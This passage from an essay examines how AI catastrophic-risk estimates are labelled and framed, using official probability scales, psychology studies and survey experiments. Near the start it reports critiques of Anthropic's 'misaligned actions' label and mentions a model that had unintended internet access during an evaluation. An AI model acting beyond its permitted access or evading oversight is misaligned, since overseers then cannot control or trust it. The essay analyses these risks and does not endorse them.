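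A label can therefore be right even if the published case for it is poor. Mowshowitz agreed with the August label of "low" for misaligned actions because so much was uncertain, but he found several of the supporting arguments weak and did not accept that Anthropic's list of eight threat pathways was sufficient. He also doubted that Anthropic would notice serious misbehaviour, since it had discovered only in a retrospective review that its models had unintended internet access during one evaluation.

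Anthropic also had one of its own models, Mythos 5, check the August section on misalignment against internal documents. According to The Next Web, the model's review called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". The review also disclosed that senior staff had argued both for and against raising the label. A published range could have shown how much they disagreed. An AI model is not an independent reviewer of its own developer, as the review acknowledged.

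METR's review does not cover the weapons labels. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has had the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report since April 2026, but it did not request one for the August edition.

### Official scales

Governments and scientific bodies have given vague probability words numerical ranges. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), which sets the standard for US intelligence analysts, has seven bands, from "almost no chance" (1–5%) and "very unlikely" (5–20%) up to "almost certain" (95–99%). The British equivalent, the probability yardstick, starts with "remote chance" (up to about 5%) and "highly unlikely" (about 10–20%). It leaves gaps between its bands so that analysts don't argue over whether a judgement is 20% or 21%.

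The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, defines its probability labels with overlapping ranges. "Unlikely" means 0–33%, "very unlikely" 0–10% and "exceptionally unlikely" 0–1%. An event with a probability of 0.3% fits all three, although the IPCC's writers would normally choose the narrowest label.

The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face, is the only one of the four designed for rare disasters. Its five likelihood bands are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The next table shows where probabilities of 0.3% and 0.003% would fall on each scale.

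| Scale | 0.3% | 0.003% |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence (ICD 203) | Below the lowest band | Below the lowest band |
| UK probability yardstick | Remote chance | Remote chance |
| IPCC | Exceptionally unlikely | Exceptionally unlikely |
| UK National Risk Register | 0.2–1% | Below 0.2% |

An American analyst following ICD 203 has no term for a 0.3% chance. A British analyst would have to call it a "remote chance", and would use the same term for a 1.5% or 4% chance. This is adequate for most intelligence work, where analysts judge things like whether a government will fall or a ceasefire will hold. But for catastrophic risk, both scales leave out nearly all the distinctions that matter.

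Righetti's two estimates fall in different bands of the Register. It assesses malicious risks over two years, so his 0.15% a year becomes 0.3%, in the second band, and 1% a year becomes 2%, in the third. They would also fall in different bands if the Register used a single year. But the lowest band has no lower limit, so it includes both one in a thousand and one in a billion. Similarly, the Register's most severe category for deaths has no upper limit. It starts at just over 1,000 deaths in the UK, so an epidemic that killed 2,000 people there would get the same score for deaths as one that killed two million.

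Drug regulators use a verbal scale for small probabilities. In the European Union, a side effect is "rare" if it affects between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 patients, and "very rare" if it affects fewer than 1 in 10,000. A company could define similar bands for the annual probability of a catastrophe, but readers might still misunderstand the labels. Many patients take "rare" and "common" to mean much higher probabilities than regulators intend.

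The official scales also separate probability from the quality of the evidence. ICD 203 tells analysts not to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence, and the IPCC has a second set of terms for confidence, based on the amount of evidence and how well it agrees. Anthropic combined the two in the phrase "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Readers can't tell whether Anthropic meant that the risk might be moderate, or only that it could not say how low the risk was.

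### How differently people read the same word

In 1951, the intelligence analyst Sherman Kent's office warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, but when he asked the colleagues who had approved the wording what they had meant, they gave probabilities ranging from 20% to 80%.

Officially defining a probability label does not ensure that readers interpret it as intended. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked volunteers to read sentences from an IPCC report and state the probability each one conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too high for unlikely events and too low for likely ones. The answers also varied with the volunteers' politics and views on climate change. Budescu and colleagues found the same bias towards 50% in a 2014 study covering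 24 countries and 17 languages.

When the test sentences included the range, as in "very unlikely (less than 10%)", readers' answers came closer to the official meaning, and readers distinguished better between the terms. The IPCC had already published its definitions, but few people look up a definition while reading.

This pull towards 50% is especially dangerous for estimates of rare catastrophes. If a company means 0.01% by "very low" and a reader takes it to mean 5%, the reader overestimates the risk by a factor of 500. Severity can add to this error. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people gave a higher number for the same phrase when the outcome was worse, so "unlikely" may suggest a higher probability for a pandemic than for a minor illness.

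An open letter from June 2026 contains the phrase "a real possibility". As an exercise, readers can write down the lowest and highest probabilities that the phrase could honestly describe before continuing.

The British yardstick's nearest term to "real possibility" is "realistic possibility", which means 40% to just under 50%. But in everyday speech, people also use "real possibility" for anything that isn't fanciful, and a 0.3% chance of a mass-casualty epidemic could qualify. Two people could both sign a letter containing the phrase even if one believed 45% and the other 0.3%, a 150-fold difference. The phrase therefore helps in gathering signatures but is a poor guide to how much to spend on prevention. A writer would have to add a defined event, a period and a probability range to make it usable.

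The choice of phrase also affects whether readers focus on the event happening or not happening. Karl Halvor Teigen and Wibecke Brun showed in 1999 that people were much more willing to recommend a treatment with "some possibility" of working than one whose success was "quite uncertain", although they took the two phrases to mean similar probabilities. "A real possibility" directs attention to the event happening. "Very low but not negligible" directs attention to both outcomes, so readers can focus on whichever they prefer.

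Many people now read long reports through AI summaries, which can also change the meaning of a risk label. Zhisheng Tang, Ke Shen and Mayank Kejriwal compared the numbers that GPT-4 and other models attached to probability words with the numbers people gave. The models matched people on some words but not on others, and their answers could change when the prompt was in Chinese. Those models are now well out of date, but if a company never defined "low", any number that even a better model supplies is a guess about what the company meant. Someone using AI to summarise a risk report should ask it to keep the original wording and to mark any number that does not come from the report.

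### What rounding to words costs

In 2018, Jeffrey Friedman, Barbara Mellers and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy using 888,328 forecasts from the US intelligence tournament that first identified superforecasters. They rounded the forecasters' percentages as if the forecasters could choose from only a few verbal categories, including those recommended for intelligence analysts. Rounding consistently reduced accuracy, most of all for the most skilled forecasters, which shows that the extra detail in their percentages was informative.

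The tournament had few questions about events as rare as an engineered epidemic, so the result doesn't prove that anyone can tell 0.3% from 0.4%. It does undermine the general claim that numbers add only false detail to political judgements. For rare events, rounding can do more damage than an accuracy score shows. Suppose a forecaster puts the annual chance of such an epidemic at 0.3% but writes "almost no chance", and the reader takes the middle of the official band, 3%. The forecaster's expected Brier score worsens by only about 0.0007. But if the epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, the reader's estimate of expected deaths is 75,000 a year instead of 7,500.

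### The case for words

The best argument for labels such as "low" is that some evidence can't support a number. In February Anthropic gave three reasons why it could not estimate real-world risk from its test results: it didn't know how skilled attackers would be, experts disagreed about how much hands-on skill matters, and it could test only harmless stand-ins for the dangerous tasks. In one trial, people planning how to acquire a biological weapon scored 63% with an earlier model and 25% without it, yet every plan contained critical failures. Converting that result into an annual probability would require several further guesses.

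Readers can also give a published number more authority than was intended. The Stern Review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction for discounting, and the figure later ended up in a headline about car crashes. People are less likely to use "low" in their own calculations. An organisation can also use a label to report a shared judgement when its members can't agree on a figure. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic acknowledged in August that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood for the dangers of automated research.

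These are good reasons not to publish a single precise figure, but weaker reasons to publish no figures at all. A range can express ignorance as well as a word can, and it also shows how much there is. If staff disagree, the company can publish the spread of their estimates. Numbers also suit readers better. Ido Erev and Brent Cohen found in 1990 that people tend to prefer receiving probabilities as numbers, even though they prefer giving them in words.

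Words are useful beside the range, since a reader may not know whether 0.2% a year is a lot. Printing both also helps show whether the word fits. Righetti's 90% interval with AI help runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year, and a writer who labelled that interval "low" would need to explain how the word could apply to the upper end.

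## How framing changes public and policy judgement

Readers can understand a probability and still react differently depending on how the writer describes the harm. Psychologists call this a framing effect. In the best-known experiment, published in 1981, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of these students, 72% chose the certain option. Other students read the same options in terms of deaths: 400 people would die for certain, or there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option. A large replication in 2014 found the same effect at about half the size.

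### Vivid harms and neglected probabilities

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that probability matters less when an outcome provokes strong feelings. They asked people to imagine an experiment with some chance of a bad outcome and say how much they would pay to avoid taking part.

| Median payment to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Losing $20 | $1 | $18 |
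| A painful but harmless electric shock | $7 | $10 |

When the probability rose 99-fold, the payment to avoid losing the money rose 18-fold, but the payment to avoid the shock rose less than 1.5-fold. Another 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. The share choosing the kiss was 35% when both prizes were certain and 70% when each had a 1% chance.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this pattern. His *Probability Neglect* (2002) says that people with strong emotions about an outcome focus on how bad it would be and give too little attention to how likely it is. He doesn't claim that they ignore probability altogether. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and the economist Richard Zeckhauser report that people who read a vivid account of a cancer caused by arsenic in drinking water would pay no more to eliminate a risk ten times as large. Reason's *Fear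 Factor* (2011) reports that an emotional description quadrupled what students would pay to avoid a one-in-a-million risk. A writer might therefore alarm readers more by describing symptoms than by reporting a tenfold increase in the probability.

The evidence that emotion causes the neglect is mixed. Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, repeated the kiss experiment with 7,218 people. 47% chose the kiss when it was unlikely and 51% when it was certain, a tiny difference in the opposite direction to the original result. They didn't repeat the electric-shock experiment, which is closer to a catastrophe. But in *A shocking experiment* (2007), people choosing between gambles with real shocks weighted probabilities much as participants had in earlier studies of money.

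People are also poor at distinguishing small probabilities when the outcome is not especially frightening. Sunstein cites a study of serious road injuries in which people would pay only 20% more for a risk reduction of 12 in 100,000 than for one of 4 in 100,000, although the first was three times as large. Tversky and Kahneman described the general pattern in 1992 with a curve. For losses, it is

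w(p) = p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69)

where p is the stated probability and w is the weight it receives in a decision. By this formula, people treat 0.3% as if it were about 1.8%, and 1.5% as if it were about 5.2%. They overreact to both risks, but a fivefold increase feels like a threefold one. Tversky and Kahneman fitted the curve to gambles with probabilities of at least 1%, so its value at 0.3% is only a rough guide.

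### Large numbers of deaths

People's concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of deaths, an effect the psychologist Paul Slovic calls "psychic numbing". In a 1997 study, David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues asked how many lives a medical institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 if the disease killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 if it killed 290,000. People seem to judge partly by the share of victims saved. A safeguard that prevents 5,000 deaths may therefore seem impressive when compared with 14,000 expected deaths from engineered epidemics, but trivial when compared with the roughly 60 million deaths each year from all causes.

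Hsee and Rottenstreich (2004), in *Music, pandas, and muggers*, distinguished valuing something by calculation from valuing it by feeling, and found that valuation by feeling is much less sensitive to scale. People who saw endangered pandas shown as dots offered more to save four than one, while those who saw appealing photographs offered about the same for either number.

There is now only weak evidence for campaigners' common advice to tell one victim's story instead of giving numbers. In 2007 Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Slovic reported that people gave about twice as much to help one named, hungry girl as they did after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Maximilian Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 1,000 people in 2023 and found no such difference.

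People often worry more about a single large disaster than about many smaller ones that kill the same total number of people, because they react to more than the death toll. Numbing alone could have the opposite effect. If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, a hazard that kills 2,500 people every year for 1,000 years would cause about 32 times as much total concern as one epidemic that kills 2.5 million.

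### Dread and unfamiliarity

In a 1987 article in *Science*, Slovic reviewed a decade of studies in which people rated hazards on qualities such as newness and whether exposure was voluntary. The qualities fell into two main groups. "Dread risk" combined lack of control, the potential for catastrophe, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. "Unknown risk" combined newness with effects that are delayed or hard to observe. The more dread a hazard aroused, the riskier people thought it was and the more they wanted governments to regulate it.

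Experts' risk ratings followed annual deaths more closely than the public's did. College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it 20th. The public knew that nuclear power killed few people in a normal year, but expected a very large death toll in a disastrous one. Part of the disagreement was therefore about the worst case, which annual deaths don't capture. People would probably rate an AI-assisted epidemic high on both dread and unfamiliarity.

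Katherine Fox-Glassman and Elke Weber repeated one of the original studies in 2016 and found broadly the same two groups of qualities. But the psychologist Lennart Sjöberg has argued that these qualities explain differences between hazards' average ratings much better than differences between people. Knowing that people generally dread a hazard therefore doesn't help much in predicting how a particular official will react.

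Fear of a technology can also affect what people believe about its benefits. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2021) reports two large replication studies covering three technologies, in which people who judged the risks higher judged the benefits lower. But risky technologies are often very useful, because otherwise few people would accept the risk. A warning about AI and weapons might make readers doubt AI's value to medicine, even if the warning contains no information about medicine.

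### Errors or reasonable concerns

*Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) treats these reactions mainly as errors that lead to harmful overreaction. Some have done harm, as when many Americans drove instead of flying after September 11. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this led to about 1,500 more road deaths over the following year.

Slovic argues that the public has a broader idea of risk than experts who count deaths. People may reasonably object more to a danger that others impose on them, that they can't control, or that benefits somebody else. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* objects to the focus on human extinction as unfair because it can draw investment and attention towards the fears of wealthy countries while people in poorer countries suffer harm from AI now.

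Concerns about consent and fairness can justify paying more to avoid an imposed risk than a voluntary one of the same size, but they don't explain well why someone would pay the same amount when the imposed risk becomes ten times larger. Denying others the right to impose any risk at all would, if applied consistently, rule out most technology, including other people's cars.

Sunstein accepts that ordinary people sometimes have rational concerns about values that experts disregard. He objects when people consider how bad an outcome is but not how likely, though he allows that focusing on the worst case may be sensible when nobody can assign probabilities. AI-enabled epidemics fall somewhere between cases where probabilities can be assigned and cases where they can't, because the estimates have such wide ranges. An official can use the probability to decide how much protection is worth buying,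 and separately use consent and fairness to decide who should pay for it and who should have a veto.

### Experiments on messages about AI

Some critics say talk of extinction distracts the public from harms that AI already causes. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either no headlines or five headlines about existential risks, immediate harms or benefits.

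The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, ratings of how serious those harms would be fell by 0.42 points out of ten, a statistically borderline result. In the larger third experiment, they rose by a negligible 0.11.

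The samples were large and the assignment was random, so this is good evidence about people's opinions just after reading a few headlines. It isn't evidence about legislators' time or research funders' budgets, which are limited in a way that worry isn't, so the critics could still be right about those.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks, if they occurred, about the same as that of immediate harms. Human extinction would be far worse than biased decisions or misinformation, so the similar ratings may reflect severe numbing. They may also reflect the rating scale, which stopped at ten and left anyone who had already given misinformation a nine almost no room to show the difference.

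In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which harms would move people to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans saw 18 messages in random sets of four and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, and those about existential risk came last.

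This method reliably ranks messages against one another, but it doesn't measure how many people each message would persuade. Participants also didn't have to act on the messages, for example by signing something. In separate focus groups, people cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to political action, and many thought retraining was their own responsibility. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could lower the theme's average, as happened with mental health.

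Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that extinction messages fail partly because reminders of death make people defensive. They acknowledge that they have not tested this for AI, and a large attempt to replicate a central finding behind the theory failed. Extinction messages also seem to be raising awareness. Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on the issue, asks Americans to name the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share who mentioned AI rose from 7% in December 2022 to 24% in its latest survey. That survey sampled about 300 people, which gives the 24% a margin of error of about five points, so the rise is probably real. But people who are aware of a danger may still be unwilling to campaign about it.

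A third kind of evidence comes from a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then answered questions and counterarguments from the physicist Greg Kestin. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Their median probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went largely unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%.

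The change is smaller than it looks from the medians. People chose among seven ranges, and the median moved by one range, from "40–60%" to "60–80%", while the mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it. Nine of the 15 people who knew little about the subject raised their answer and none lowered it, while two of the ten who called themselves experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

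The survey can show that some people who chose to attend this event gave higher answers about an hour later. It had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker in the room, although the answers were anonymous. The results include only half of the roughly 180 people present, and one of the researchers was the speaker. The survey also doesn't show what the public believes. When AI researchers answered a similar question in 2023, without the assumption about companies, their median answer was 5%.

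The share of the audience who were "very" or "completely" confident in their answer also rose, from 17% to 28%, with the largest increase among newcomers. A single event made people more confident about a question on which specialists disagree widely, and that may matter more than the change in the median.

### How officials respond to probabilities

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) found, in tests with 407 national security professionals and 3,017 members of the public, that people who read probabilities as numbers instead of words were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather further information. Many intelligence agencies have avoided numerical probabilities because they fear the opposite, that numbers will make guesses look scientific and encourage officials to take risks.

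When people had to estimate the probabilities themselves, however, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially those who were already poor at the task. An agency could therefore give its decision-makers numbers while training the analysts who produce the estimates.

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, later collected 63,130 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 58% of the time. The officials were particularly prone to false positives, judging statements to be true too readily, which could lead them to exaggerate threats. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence.

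In this larger study, officials had similar biases whether they answered in words or numbers, so the extra overconfidence in the 2017 experiments may not generalize. The answers were also quick responses to a survey. Friedman cites an earlier study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Colleagues and managers may remove some overconfidence from a report before it reaches a minister, or make the report too cautious. None of these studies shows how officials respond to a 0.3% chance of a catastrophe.

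### The one percent doctrine and the *Challenger* warning

In November 2001, US intelligence officials told Vice President Dick Cheney that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met al-Qaeda's leaders. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Cheney replied that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind called this the "one percent doctrine" and argued that it shaped American policy up to and beyond the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

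Treating a 1% chance as a certainty multiplies the expected harm by 100. If the weapon would kill 500,000 people, a 1% chance means 5,000 expected deaths, which is ample reason for an urgent investigation. But the doctrine would also seem to justify a response that killed 50,000 people, ten times as many as it could be expected to save. The doctrine also gives no way to set priorities. If a government faced 100 unrelated threats with a 1% chance each, it would have to respond fully to all of them, when on average only one would be real.

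The loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* is the opposite case. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, warned that cold weather could stop rubber seals from working. *Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) recounts that the company's managers first recommended a delay. After NASA officials objected, the managers overruled their engineers. The seals failed and all seven crew members died. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, later said they had been expected to prove the launch was unsafe, when the usual practice was to prove it was safe.

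NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure on a shuttle flight at 1 in 100,000, while engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put it at about 1 in 100. *Challenger* was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. The chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 22% at the engineers' rate and 0.025% at the managers'. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

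Before the *Challenger* disaster, officials should have asked why two groups in the shuttle programme disagreed about the risk by a factor of 1,000. The disaster can't show how often officials should act on warnings, because it is famous for a warning that came true. In 1976, by contrast, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine influenza epidemic that never came.

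### Whose interests a frame serves

Companies can gain from making AI sound either dangerous or safe. Price quotes a *Nature* editorial arguing that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms by encouraging investment and weakening the case for regulation. But a company about to release a model has an incentive to call its risk "very low".

Campaigners choose frames for their effect. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want to mobilise the public, and they hope that concern about jobs and children will lead to safety testing and liability laws that also reduce catastrophic risks. This may be good strategy, but it means the harm a campaign advertises may not be the one that most worries the campaigners.

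Sceptics have interests too, including attention and funding for the problems they study. The *Nature* editorial contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with "actual risks", which treats the probability of catastrophe as zero without arguing that it is. Price objects that the editors lacked the expertise to justify such certainty. He also criticises them for attacking the motives of worried scientists, because a person with something to gain may still be right.

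Motives are more useful for deciding which claims to check first. A finding that goes against a researcher's leanings deserves some extra credit. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes described existential risk as "sci-fi doom" when she announced her results. Any bias she had probably didn't favour finding that such warnings are harmless.

Governments can also use framing deliberately. Sunstein advises them to emphasise the worst case instead of the statistics when they want to increase concern about a genuine danger. To reduce concern about a tiny risk, they may do better to change the subject, since discussing the risk can raise concern even when most of the discussion is reassuring. Both tactics could work, but neither makes the public better at judging future risks.

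Readers can guard against framing effects by restating a claim as an opponent would frame it. The claims below are invented, but their figures come from the estimates discussed earlier.

| Claim | Restatement | What the claim left out |
|---|---|---|
| Campaigner: "AI could help a terrorist kill millions." | "In one model, the chance of an epidemic with over a million deaths is about 0.5% a year, if AI gains certain abilities and nobody adds safeguards." | The probability and the conditions |
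| Company: "The risk from our model is very low." | "If that means 0.1% a year, and an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, the model adds 2,500 expected deaths a year." | The size of the harm |
| Sceptic: "Nobody has ever started an epidemic with AI." | "Even 80 years without an engineered epidemic would be compatible with a risk of up to 3.75% a year." | How little a short record can show |
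| Official: "We can't accept even a 1% chance." | "We would respond in the same way if the chance were 100%." | The cost of the response |

If the restatement changes a reader's mind, at least one of their two reactions was to the wording. The reader then has to find out which assumption matters. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyse arguments about AI from a popular interview podcast, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed mainly about forecasts and what causes what, and less about values. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how quickly AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures. Evidence can help answer both questions, but a more frightening or soothing description can't.
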